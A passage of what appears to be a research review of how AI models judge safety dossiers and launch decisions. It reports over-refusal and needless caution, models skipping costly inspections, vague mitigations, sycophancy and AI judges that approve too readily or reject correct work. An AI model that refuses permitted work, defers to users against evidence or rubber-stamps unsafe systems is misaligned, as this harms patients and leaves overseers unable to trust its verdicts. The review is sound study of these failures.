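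These results are much more reassuring than the ManagerBench scores. The models are mostly newer, but the situations were also easier. The report stated the problem plainly, a model that halted lost only the points for a launch, and nobody described the harm as untraceable or threatened to shut the model down. A dossier with a missing test is harder, because the problem isn't stated in any report.

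The models' main weakness came earlier, when they decided whether to check for a problem. In the version that offered a named report, Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. The severity of the possible problem had a large effect, raising o3's inspection rate from 15% to 89%. Increasing the stated probability of a problem from 10% to 70% had much less effect and raised no model's inspection rate by more than 21 points.

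The probability of a problem should strongly affect the decision to inspect. If every problem led to a failed launch, finding one in time would save 150 points. A report would then be worth an average of 15 points when the chance of a problem was 10% and 105 points when it was 70%, so a model should spend 60 points on it only in the second case. The prompts didn't say how often a problem leads to failure, so this calculation gives only the direction and rough size of the effect. It still casts doubt on the models' explanations, because at least 92% of the reasons they gave for inspecting were about weighing costs and benefits. In a follow-up on selected cases, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned a raised probability in over 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30%.

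In a separate set of 50 scenarios, every model always inspected the evidence when it was free and brought no obligation. When it cost 60 points, GPT-5.5 inspected in 33% of runs, o3 in 18%, Sonnet 4.6 in 32% and Opus 4.8 in 72%. Tafveez also tested whether models avoid evidence because they would have to fix what they find. When inspection was free but o3 had to fix any problems it found, it inspected in 86% of runs. This fell to 40% when o3 was also warned that the duty might delay or cancel the launch, so the threat to the launch deterred it much more than the duty did. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept inspecting in both conditions.

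When models proceeded after a partial mitigation, they often described it vaguely. A grading model judged the mitigation generic or unrelated to the danger in 91% of GPT-5.5's explanations, 94% of o3's, 64% of Opus 4.8's and 20% of Sonnet 4.6's. These figures are approximate, because two human raters agreed with the grading model's labels only 68% and 81% of the time. The prompt asked for a short justification, not a plan, but an approval with such a vague condition still contains nothing that anyone could check.

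### Does mentioning a safeguard soften the verdict?

A model might criticise a system less when its dossier describes safeguards, even if those safeguards do nothing. For example, if the controller's developers wrote three pages about their emergency line, a model might object less to the missing drift test, even though the line is closed at night, when drift is most dangerous. No published study appears to have tested this.

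Tafveez's experiment comes closest to answering this question. For each model, Tafveez took 45 cases in which it had gone ahead with the launch, with or without a partial mitigation, and replaced the problem with one harder to mitigate. All four models then halted the launch in every case. The prospect of fixing the problem had evidently influenced their earlier decisions strongly. But a problem that is harder to fix is also more serious, so the models may have been right to stop.

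A cleaner test would use two dossiers with the same hazard and residual risk, one of which also describes a safeguard that doesn't affect the hazard. The researchers would ask for the model's risk estimate and its verdict in separate conversations. If the model gave a lower estimate for the dossier with the safeguard, it would have wrongly believed that the safeguard reduced the risk. If its estimates were the same but it approved that dossier more often, the mention of a safeguard would have made it more tolerant of a danger it had judged correctly.

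### "Should we deploy?" and "Should we delay?"

The wording of the question may also change a model's answer. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic moral dilemmas. The first study used 22 dilemmas to compare 285 Americans with models from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 generations. When the choice was between acting and doing nothing, the models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing. A second study, with 490 people, found the same preference. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", which people did not, so these models' advice depended on how the question was phrased even when the physical action stayed the same.

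Suppose a model with this tendency reviews the insulin controller. Given the same dossier, it answers no both to "Should we deploy it on Monday?" and to "Should we delay it beyond Monday?" These answers contradict each other, because the first keeps the controller out of use and the second lets patients start using it.

The preference for doing nothing complicates this because its effect depends on what happens by default. Doing nothing keeps the controller off the market if nobody has scheduled a launch, but allows the launch if it will go ahead unless someone objects. Both biases would therefore favour approval when a team asks "Should we stop Monday's launch?" and oppose it when the team asks "Should we start selling this?" It is unknown whether Cheung and colleagues' findings apply to safety reviews or to current models. A user can easily check by asking both questions in separate conversations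 and seeing whether the answers conflict.

Even smaller changes can matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier study in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed Llama 2's apparent preference. The earlier study had also distributed the characters unevenly between the two labels, so a model that favoured one label could seem to favour the young, for example. With a balanced set, some models chose more or less at random on several characteristics, but they remained accurate when one option was clearly right. These are old models, and the original prompt demanded a one-word answer, which left no room for reasoning. The contrast between clear and unclear cases is still relevant because partial safeguards tend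 to produce cases where no option is clearly right.

In Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu's *CROCODILE TEARS*, from Harvard, models rated some choices as difficult but varied little in what they chose. Four models from 2024 and 2025 each answered 15 times as the head of a company or in a similar role. When a moral value competed with a practical one, such as worker safety with profit, they chose the moral value in all 60 trials. When two moral values competed, such as worker safety and reducing pollution, they rated the decision as about twice as difficult. People tend to split roughly evenly on such choices, but the models picked the same option in 52 of 60 trials, usually the one that dealt with the more immediate threat to life.

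Hubbard and colleagues infer a hidden moral ranking despite the difficulty expressed in the models' answers. Part of the pattern may instead come from the order of the options. When both values were practical rather than moral, the models picked the first option 26 times and the second three times, with the rest undecided. The option they favoured in the moral conflicts was also listed first. Results from Oh and Demberg suggest that Hubbard and colleagues should have swapped the order before drawing conclusions about values.

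GPT-4o was tested in both this experiment and ManagerBench. It always put safety first when choosing directly between workers' safety and profit, but it avoided harming people in only 44% of the ManagerBench scenarios, where it had a target to meet and the harm was described as small. A model's answer to "Is safety more important than the launch date?" is therefore poor evidence of what it will recommend when a real dossier presents a small risk and a large benefit.

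### Excessive caution

Tests that count only dangerous choices miss cases where a model wrongly withholds approval. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 60% of the main benchmarks for AI agents measure only unsafe behaviour. A model that refused every task would get a perfect score on them.

Someone relying on Claude Sonnet 4's objections in ManagerBench would learn little about whether people were at risk. The model gave up its target in 96% of the scenarios with harm to people, but also in 87% of those where only objects were at risk. In a set split evenly between the two kinds of scenario, only about 52% of its objections would involve harm to people, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The figure for GPT-4o would be about 94%, so its objections would be a much better sign of danger to people, although it missed most of the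 dangerous cases.

*Position* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues that overcautious health advice also does direct harm. People with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder often seek reassurance online, and a warning about a negligible risk can make them more anxious or send them for tests they don't need. The researchers put 21 reassurance-seeking questions to the web versions of three chatbots. In one, a user who had walked past a dog and wasn't sure whether it had touched them asked about rabies. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended washing the area and contacting medical authorities at once. Overall, it recommended unnecessary medical visits in 52% of its answers, compared with 19% for GPT-5 and none for Qwen.

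The evidence for these rates is thin, because one of the researchers labelled the answers and a second rater who checked ten of them agreed only moderately. Guo and colleagues also left out questions where the danger was real, so a chatbot that reassured everyone would have done very well. In reply to the objection that erring toward caution prevents more harm overall, they say that a model with better judgement could reassure anxious users without missing real emergencies. That is true, but a model whose judgement is no better will miss more emergencies if it raises fewer false alarms, and someone has to decide how many of each to accept.

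The newest models still face this trade-off. *SayDo* (2026) tested them on hazardous and harmless robot tasks, which they carried out either by giving a single answer or by controlling the robot step by step. In step-by-step control, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished, while the other four models left 9% to 12%. Every model either acted unsafely in at least a quarter of the hazardous episodes or left at least a fifth of the harmless tasks unfinished.

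Offering models a safe way to finish the job reduced unsafe actions from 40% to 25% of episodes in step-by-step control, and from 18% to 8% when models gave a single answer. The researchers infer that some of the unsafe actions came from a drive to complete the task rather than from indifference to the danger. But models took the safe route in only 29% of the step-by-step episodes that had one, compared with 55% of the single-answer episodes. The GPT models declined the task in 84% of the step-by-step episodes with a safe route. Claude Fable 5.2 used the safe route most often. For the insulin controller, the safe route might be a ward pilot, which a reviewer would miss if it considered only full approval or refusal.

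## Do training and question format favour approval?

Models may also approve too readily because of how developers train them or how users ask for the verdict.

### Why grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination partly to grading. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined worked this way, and the tenth gave partial credit for admitting ignorance. Developers tune and choose models partly on such scores, and the researchers think this leads them to favour models that guess.

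Suppose a test instead deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is between 0 and 1. A model that has probability p of being right expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers, and zero if it says "I don't know". Multiplying the expression by 1 − t reduces it to p − t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points. For t = 0 there is no penalty, and any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

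Nobody appears to have tested this argument on deployment verdicts, so applying it to them is an inference. Suppose training gives one point for approving a system that meets the standard or rejecting one that doesn't, and nothing for withholding approval. If a model assigns a 60% probability to the insulin controller meeting its standard, its expected score is 0.6 points for approving, 0.4 for rejecting and 0 for withholding approval. It will approve any system that is more likely than not to meet its standard. This amounts to setting H equal to D in the threshold formula, which gives a decision threshold of 50%. A 99-point penalty for every wrong verdict would lower the threshold to 1%.

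This incentive favours any definite verdict, not just approval, so a model that thought the controller 60% likely to fail would reject it. It leads to false approvals mainly when a system is probably safe but the evidence falls short of the standard, which is common when developers submit a system they believe in. A user who demands a yes or no causes the same problem however the model was trained, because neither answer lets the model request the drift test.

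### Stating the penalty

If grading is the problem, telling models the penalty for a wrong answer might help. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions, with the scoring rule in the prompt. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but under rules equivalent to penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a model that always said "I don't know" would have done.

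The same experiment tested a simple precaution: the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and right answers, so it lowered the model's ordinary accuracy score. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the precaution improved the score at every penalty. Common grading can therefore favour the more reckless version of a model. The claim that such grading made today's models reckless still rests on an argument from incentives.

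Some models ignored stated penalties for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on 1,273 medical questions under five scoring rules, one of which deducted 25 points for a wrong answer, and no model ever abstained. At that penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than 96% confident. The lowest error rate in the study was about 6%, and a model with that error rate would average −0.56 points per question if it answered everything. On harder, graduate-level science questions, several models did respond to penalties, and GPT-4o abstained 21% of the time when the penalty was 100 points.

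The models may have had usable estimates of their own uncertainty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence stayed stable as penalties rose and still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, but the models did not abstain accordingly. By contrast, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o abstained more when it was less confident, even without a stated threshold. Both results could occur if a model has its own confidence threshold for answering but adjusts it too little when the stakes change, as some models did in the triage study by Yamin and colleagues.

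Developers can train models directly to state accurate confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding a model only for whether its answer is right often makes its confidence less accurate, and adds a penalty equal to the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. A model that is 90% confident and wrong loses 0.81 points. Training with this penalty improved accuracy and calibration. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains one model to follow whatever confidence target the user states, whereas earlier methods fixed a single penalty during training. A deployment reviewer would need that flexibility because a reactor and a scheduling app require very different confidence thresholds.

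### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that often had no definite answer. In one, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. The correct response was to abstain, which a model could do by asking for the weight, pointing out that it was missing or admitting uncertainty. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where the training had made their answers more accurate.

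The reasoning models often wrote down doubts but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models could internally detect that a problem was unsolvable but failed to report it.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training models to maximise correct answers biases them towards definite answers. The 24% drop does not test this well, because both reasoning models had learned by imitating worked examples rather than from right-or-wrong rewards. Their results for Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, are better evidence, because abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

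Tülu's results also point to another cause. Earlier training stages made the model abstain more often on most kinds of question, but not on those with missing context, the kind most like a dossier with a missing test. On those questions, abstention fell sharply while the model was learning from example answers, before any right-or-wrong reward. The researchers suggest that the examples included too few questions with missing context, though they did not test this by adding more.

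More recent models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained 36% to 49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. The increase was statistically clear for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each. A model that abstains often may therefore be poor at noticing when it should abstain.

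Training a model with rewards for right or wrong answers need not discourage it from abstaining if leaving a question open can count as a right answer. Bi and colleagues trained their accident investigator this way.

### Taking a side on mixed evidence

Models do not always choose a non-committal verdict when one is available. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models factual claims along with evidence that human fact-checkers had collected. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by people with lung disease. A panel of three models answered "refutes" rather than "conflicting", with an average confidence of 96%.

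The panel took a side on 28 (19%) of 150 claims that the dataset labelled as conflicting. Four newer models, tested individually, took a side on 21% to 48%. The models therefore used a non-committal verdict most of the time, but the prompt strongly encouraged this. It listed the conditions for "conflicting", told them not to reduce mixed evidence to one side, and gave three examples. When Xu used a prompt that only named the four verdicts, the newer models took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

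Xu also asked the models in a separate conversation whether the evidence was two-sided. The two models on which this check worked well identified the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly taken a side, so detecting the conflict often did not change their verdict. However, Xu had switched off or minimised the newer models' reasoning, which may have made this worse, and nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels.

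The models wrongly answered "refutes" as well as "supports", so the experiment shows a preference for definite verdicts rather than for approval. Xu mentions the grading incentive as a possible explanation but did not test it.

Xu proposes having one component suggest a verdict and another decide whether the evidence justifies it. In a small demonstration, a second model broke each claim into parts. If it found mixed evidence on an important part, a fixed rule changed the verdict to "conflicting". The rule also withheld any remaining one-sided verdict given with low confidence. The gain over a confidence threshold alone was modest and could have been due to chance, and Xu does not present the demonstration as a solution.

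Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, tested a stricter rule on a small model acting as a judge between candidate answers. The judge could overrule the majority answer only if its own choice appeared word for word in the evidence and the majority's did not. The rule could also substitute a corrected answer found in the evidence. Correct answers rose from 47 to 52 out of 300, too small a gain to be conclusive. A 30-question trial gave a stronger reason to restrict the judge, because with full authority it did ten percentage points worse than a simple majority vote. A similar rule for the insulin controller would block approval outright without a passed drift test.

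### Judges that accept nearly everything

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), from the National University of Singapore and the University of Massachusetts, found in *Beyond Consensus* that AI models tend to accept the feedback they judge. The researchers had 14 models judge feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty high-school Python programs. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

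A judge like this can have high overall accuracy while catching little of the invalid feedback. If 90% of the feedback is valid, a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback is right 89% of the time. But about 8% of the feedback it accepts is invalid, only slightly less than the 10% in the whole set. If models judged safety dossiers this way, their approval would be almost no evidence that a dossier was sound.

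Majority voting does little to correct a bias that most judges share. Suppose 14 judges make independent mistakes and each catches 25% of invalid feedback. The chance that at least eight of them reject a given invalid piece is only about 1%, but the chance that at least four do is 48%. Jain and colleagues therefore recommend a *minority veto*, which rejects feedback if a few judges object (four of 14 in their study).

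According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, the Singapore team's project page, the largest error in estimating how much of a model's feedback is valid was 2.8% with the veto, compared with 14.8% with majority voting. Correcting for each judge's known bias reduced it to 1.2% but needed about 200 hours of human labelling. Wrongly rejected feedback and missed errors can cancel out in these estimates, so a safety reviewer would also need to know whether the veto stops the right dossiers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that adding judges to a majority vote helped little because real judges share mistakes.

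Examples in a prompt can make a model more likely to approve. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a model judged answers to questions about videos after seeing some sample verdicts. When most of the samples were acceptances, it accepted 86% of answers on one dataset (29.5 points above the human consensus) and 83% on another (19.5 points above). When most were rejections, it stayed within 1.5 points of the consensus. This was an experiment, but only one set of samples leaned towards acceptance, so something else about that set may have contributed. A company that shows a model its past decisions, most of them approvals, could accidentally make the model more likely to approve.

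### Judges that reject correct work

Other judges err in the opposite direction. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a requirement and a program and asked whether the program met the requirement. Each of the more than 700 tasks had a correct and a faulty program. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a fix if the verdict was "no". The table covers one of their three sets of tasks. Each cell shows the share of correct programs rejected, then the share of faulty programs accepted.

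| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26%, 2% | 59%, 0% | 73%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26%, 2% | 34%, 1% | 36%, 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26%, 9% | 23%, 7% | 34%, 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57%, 17% | 87%, 7% | 84%, 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36%, 7% | 31%, 15% | 49%, 5% |

Even with the shortest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. Asking for more detail usually made the models stricter. The prompts requested the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation could not have affected it. The request itself changed the standard the models applied, perhaps because a prompt that describes what to do after a "no" makes "no" seem expected. Yu and colleagues saw a similar shift in GPT-4.1's ratings of safety cases.

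The stricter prompt may still be worth using when the stakes are high. On a larger set of tasks, asking GPT-4o for an explanation reduced the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to zero, but increased the correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. That is about 14 extra false rejections for each false acceptance avoided, which is worthwhile if a false acceptance is more than 14 times as bad as a false rejection. The ratio would be worse in practice if faulty programs were rarer than in this test, where they made up half the total.

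The extra rejections also take time to investigate, because the reasons given can be persuasive. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrongly rejecting a program. Nearly half claimed a logic error that did not exist, and another 14% relied on a requirement nobody had stated. The equivalent in a safety review would be withholding the insulin controller for lack of a test its standard doesn't require.

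The code study does not refute the Singapore result, because judging written feedback differs from checking a program against a requirement, and the studies used different prompts. But together they count against the idea that language models approve too readily in general. The same model might be lenient when judging a controller's written dossier and too strict when checking the controller's software.

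### How presentation changes a score

In scientific peer review, as in safety review, a reviewer reads a long document by people who want it approved. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference with machine-written papers on the same topics. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the machine-written papers average scores that were 0.14 to 0.33 points higher on a ten-point scale. *Self-preference*, a model's tendency to favour its own output or that of similar models, may explain part of the difference.

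The machine-written papers reported results predicted by a model, and nobody ran the experiments. The researchers kept the claimed improvements no larger than those in the matching human papers, so larger improvements do not explain the higher scores. The reviewers could not have known from the text that the experiments had not been run, but a model reading a dossier of invented test results could not tell from the text that they were invented either.

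On the 15 pairs where the models most favoured the machine-written paper, human annotators preferred the human-written one in 57% of judgments and the machine-written one in 33%. These pairs were extreme cases, so they exaggerate how often people and models disagree.

Li and colleagues also had a model polish human-written papers while preserving their content. After it had rewritten 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the acceptance mark of 6. This is experimental evidence that presentation affects the score, although some of the increase may have been deserved because the writing was clearer. A quarter-point change could alter the decision only for papers near the mark, but a partly safeguarded system may well be a similarly borderline case.

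Authors' names and affiliations can also affect a model's recommendations. In *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini reviewed ten papers many times under invented names, with affiliations at either Harvard or Stanford or at less prestigious universities nearby. Showing any author and affiliation lowered the rate of rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. Papers from the less prestigious universities received lower quality scores in every field, though the effect on rejections was smaller and mostly disappeared after correction for the number of comparisons.

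GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and ten papers is a small sample. If the effect carries over to newer models and safety dossiers, a famous manufacturer's device would get an easier review. Howell and colleagues recommend hiding authors' identities. Hiding a device manufacturer's identity could also hide its safety record, which can be evidence, but the dossier could describe that record without naming the company.

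### Could a candid dossier score worse?

Li and colleagues found that model reviewers also scored papers about failures, risks and limitations 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than matched papers that proposed a new method and had received the same score from human reviewers. The researchers speculate that the gap comes from training models to prefer positive responses, but they did not test that explanation.

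Min and colleagues found that models detect a gap more easily when the text states it. Suppose two companies have built the same insulin controller and neither has tested its alarm for sensor drift. One states this in its summary, while the other describes nine passed tests and doesn't mention the missing alarm test. A model may well approve only the second company's controller, although both are equally unready.

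The peer-review result suggests a further disadvantage for the candid company, but the comparison is loose because most of the low-scoring papers exposed failures in AI models generally, whereas a candid company discloses weaknesses in its own system. Li and colleagues cite a closer match, a finding by Ye and colleagues (2024) that model reviewers can give too much weight to limitations that authors disclose. No published study appears to have compared safety dossiers that disclose weaknesses with those that omit them, so this disadvantage remains a hypothesis.

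If the penalty exists, asking the model to be more lenient about admitted gaps would be the wrong remedy, because it would then wrongly approve the candid company's controller too. Treating every required test as failed until the dossier contains a passing result would give both companies the same verdict. But this rule would not help a company that discovers a fault the standard does not list. Reporting the fault may delay that company's approval, while a competitor that found the same fault and kept quiet could pass.

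## How does mistaken approval differ from deference?

In most of the experiments described so far, the person asking had no stake in the answer. Someone who asks about a real launch usually does, and the model can often infer this. If it then approves a system that isn't ready, it may have misjudged the evidence in the dossier, deferred to the user, or both.

### Four ways to reach the same verdict

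If a user asks "Is this ready?" about the insulin controller, which is still missing its drift test, and the model says yes, the model is mistaken. It isn't deferring, because nobody has hinted at an answer.

Suppose the model answers no to that question, but answers yes when the user adds "We're all hoping to launch on Monday." This is *sycophancy*, a shift toward what the user seems to want without any new evidence. If the user instead writes "Draft a memo approving the controller", a model that drafts it is following an instruction. The memo is weak evidence of the verdict the model would have given if asked.

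A user may also know something that isn't in the dossier. If she says that she is the test engineer and the alarm passed its drift test this morning, the model should become more confident in the controller, even if she also wants to launch. If the standard requires a test report, the model should still wait for it before approving the launch.

Verdicts alone cannot distinguish mistaken approval from deference, and even full replies may not be enough. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A program that read only the replies identified the kind with 57.8% accuracy, while the model's internal activity separated all three perfectly. That perfect score may partly reflect differences between the situations. For most users, the practical method is to change one thing about the conversation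 and see whether the verdict changes.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In the test closest to a safety review, users asked for feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution. The assistants were more positive when the user claimed to like the work or to have written it, and more negative when the user disliked it. In another test, the user questioned the assistant's answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions.

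Deference seems to come partly from the human ratings that developers use for training. In 15,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also preferred truthful answers, so the ratings rewarded both.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 versions of open models would drop an answer when a user objected. Versions trained only to predict text rarely did, but every version with further training did. When the objection named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up answers they were confident in as often as answers they were unsure of. A reviewer's confidence in its verdict may therefore do little to keep it from giving in to a determined user.

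### When a user's opinion is evidence

Bayes' rule tells a reviewer how far to move when a user says that a system is ready:

odds after = odds before × P(says "ready" if it is ready) / P(says "ready" if it is not)

Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that a controller meets its standard, or odds of 1.5 to 1. An independent engineer then says the controller is ready. She says this about 80% of systems that are ready and 40% of those that aren't, so her opinion doubles the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A sales manager who calls every system ready should not change the estimate. If the model moves from 60% to 75% in response to either person, it is updating reasonably on the engineer's opinion but deferring to the manager. Even at 75%, there is a 25% chance that the controller falls short, which is far too high for approval if the maximum acceptable chance is 1%.

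Nobody knows these probabilities for a real user, so researchers need another baseline. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for a probability in three versions of the same case: with no opinion, with a named third party's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. The change from the first version to the second measures the effect of hearing anyone's opinion, and the further change in the third measures the added effect of the opinion coming from the user.

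GPT-4o-mini's estimates shifted by 0.40 in log-odds overall, enough to move an estimate from 50% to 60%. About four fifths of that shift appeared when the opinion came from a third party. Llama 3.2 1B shifted by 1.16, enough to move an estimate from 50% to 76%, and the whole shift depended on the opinion coming from the user. By this measure GPT-4o-mini is barely sycophantic, but someone could still get a false approval from it by quoting a colleague's opinion.

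Atwell and colleagues also compared each model's final estimate with the one that Bayes' rule implied from its own earlier answers. The user's opinion added to the error when a model had moved its estimate too far, but usually brought the model closer to the right estimate when it had moved too little. Similarly, a cautious user could talk a careless reviewer out of a mistaken approval without giving it any reason, and the verdict would be right by luck.

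In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) question whether models defer to users mainly to please them. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 on factual questions, adding to each a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. It also made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer.

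These results suggest that the models give too much weight to a user's belief as evidence. But in both versions of the audience test, the models were told that only factual accuracy would count, which may have removed the temptation to please. A user's wish to launch on Monday is also not a belief about a fact. A sycophantic safety reviewer would be doing something closer to overpraising a user's work, and Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that overpraising shares a mechanism with factual sycophancy.

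Reasonable updating also requires a model to consider the speaker's expertise. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) varied users' stated expertise and found that two small open models reacted to the users' opinions but not to their expertise. Those models would give the engineer's and the sales manager's opinions the same weight.

### Pressure in personal advice

In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) tested how models respond to user pressure about decisions with serious consequences for the user. Their 100 questions covered breaking up, having children, quitting a job, moving abroad and making a large investment. Five models answered on a five-point scale from "yes" to "no", with "need more information" in the middle. The user then applied one of seven kinds of pressure, and the model answered again.

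In a separate test, the models answered freely and GPT-4o rated the safety of their advice. The table gives the main results for both tests.

| Model | Pressed for a decision | Contradicted | Rated safe | Answers containing no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Often moved toward "no" | Held firm or moved toward "yes" | 90% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Moved slightly toward "yes" | Often moved toward the middle | 97% | 5% |
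| GPT-4o-mini | Shifted noticeably | Often moved toward the middle | 99.6% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Shifted strongly | Mostly held firm or moved toward the middle | 99.7% | 42% |
| o4-mini | Mostly held firm | Mostly held firm or moved toward the middle | 100% | 9% |

Most models, especially GPT-4o and Claude, moved toward "yes" when the user wanted to go ahead and asked them to agree. Almost all moved toward "no" when the user didn't want to go ahead, and GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek did so in over 70% of cases.

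This pressure combines several of the causes. "Give me a clear decision" is an instruction, so a model that drops its "need more information" answer may only be obeying it. "Most experts give a different answer" is a claim about evidence, so some change in the answer is reasonable. "I want to do it. Agree with me" combines a wish with an order. The results show that models change their answers under pressure, but not how much of that change is sycophancy.

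These findings also don't reliably rank the models. The results section describes o4-mini as the most stable model under every kind of pressure, but the discussion describes it as the most likely to give in when a user demanded a decision.

The safety ratings penalised models for telling the user what to do, even when the advice was good. Claude lost points for advising people to leave clearly abusive partners and for opposing plainly unsound investments. Cahyono and Subramanian link safety to asking questions, but the table offers little support for this. GPT-4o asked no questions in 42% of its answers and scored 99.7%, while DeepSeek asked the most and scored lower.

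Their last experiment tried to control caution from inside a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts through it, averaged its internal activity for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average(high stakes) − average(low stakes)

They then added a multiple of v to the model's activity while it answered, or subtracted one. Adding it made answers to everyday questions more hesitant, and subtracting it made answers to serious questions more direct. But the published examples also show that the change damaged some answers. When asked whether to take a walk or stretch, the altered model advised thinking carefully before buying a laptop. A safety reviewer altered this way might sound more careful without being any better at finding a missing test.

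More recently, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined real conversations. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 18% of advice conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Pushback may not explain the whole difference. It was most common in relationship conversations, which had a high rate of sycophancy, and the grader partly judged whether Claude held its position when challenged, a test Claude can fail only if the user challenges it. After training on examples modelled on such pushback, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship advice, but Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from that training.

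### Newer models and assigned tasks

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far models' answers follow users' apparent beliefs. They wrote 32 prompts about each of 349 claims, some credulous and some sceptical, and screened out prompts that introduced new evidence. Other models then estimated how strongly each prompt and each answer supported the claim. For each claim, the researchers fitted a line:

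log-odds of support in the answer = a + b × log-odds of support in the prompt

The Pander Score is the average slope b, multiplied by 100. A score of zero means the answers do not follow the user. The table lists August 2026 scores for question prompts and task prompts.

| Model | Question | Task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
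| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

Suppose a model gives a claim 50% support when the user seems undecided. If the user instead sounds 90% sure and asks a question, Claude Fable 5's support would stay close to 50% and GLM-5.2's would rise to about 65%. If the user sounds just as sure but assigns a task, support would rise to about 60% for Claude Fable 5 and 82% for GLM-5.2.

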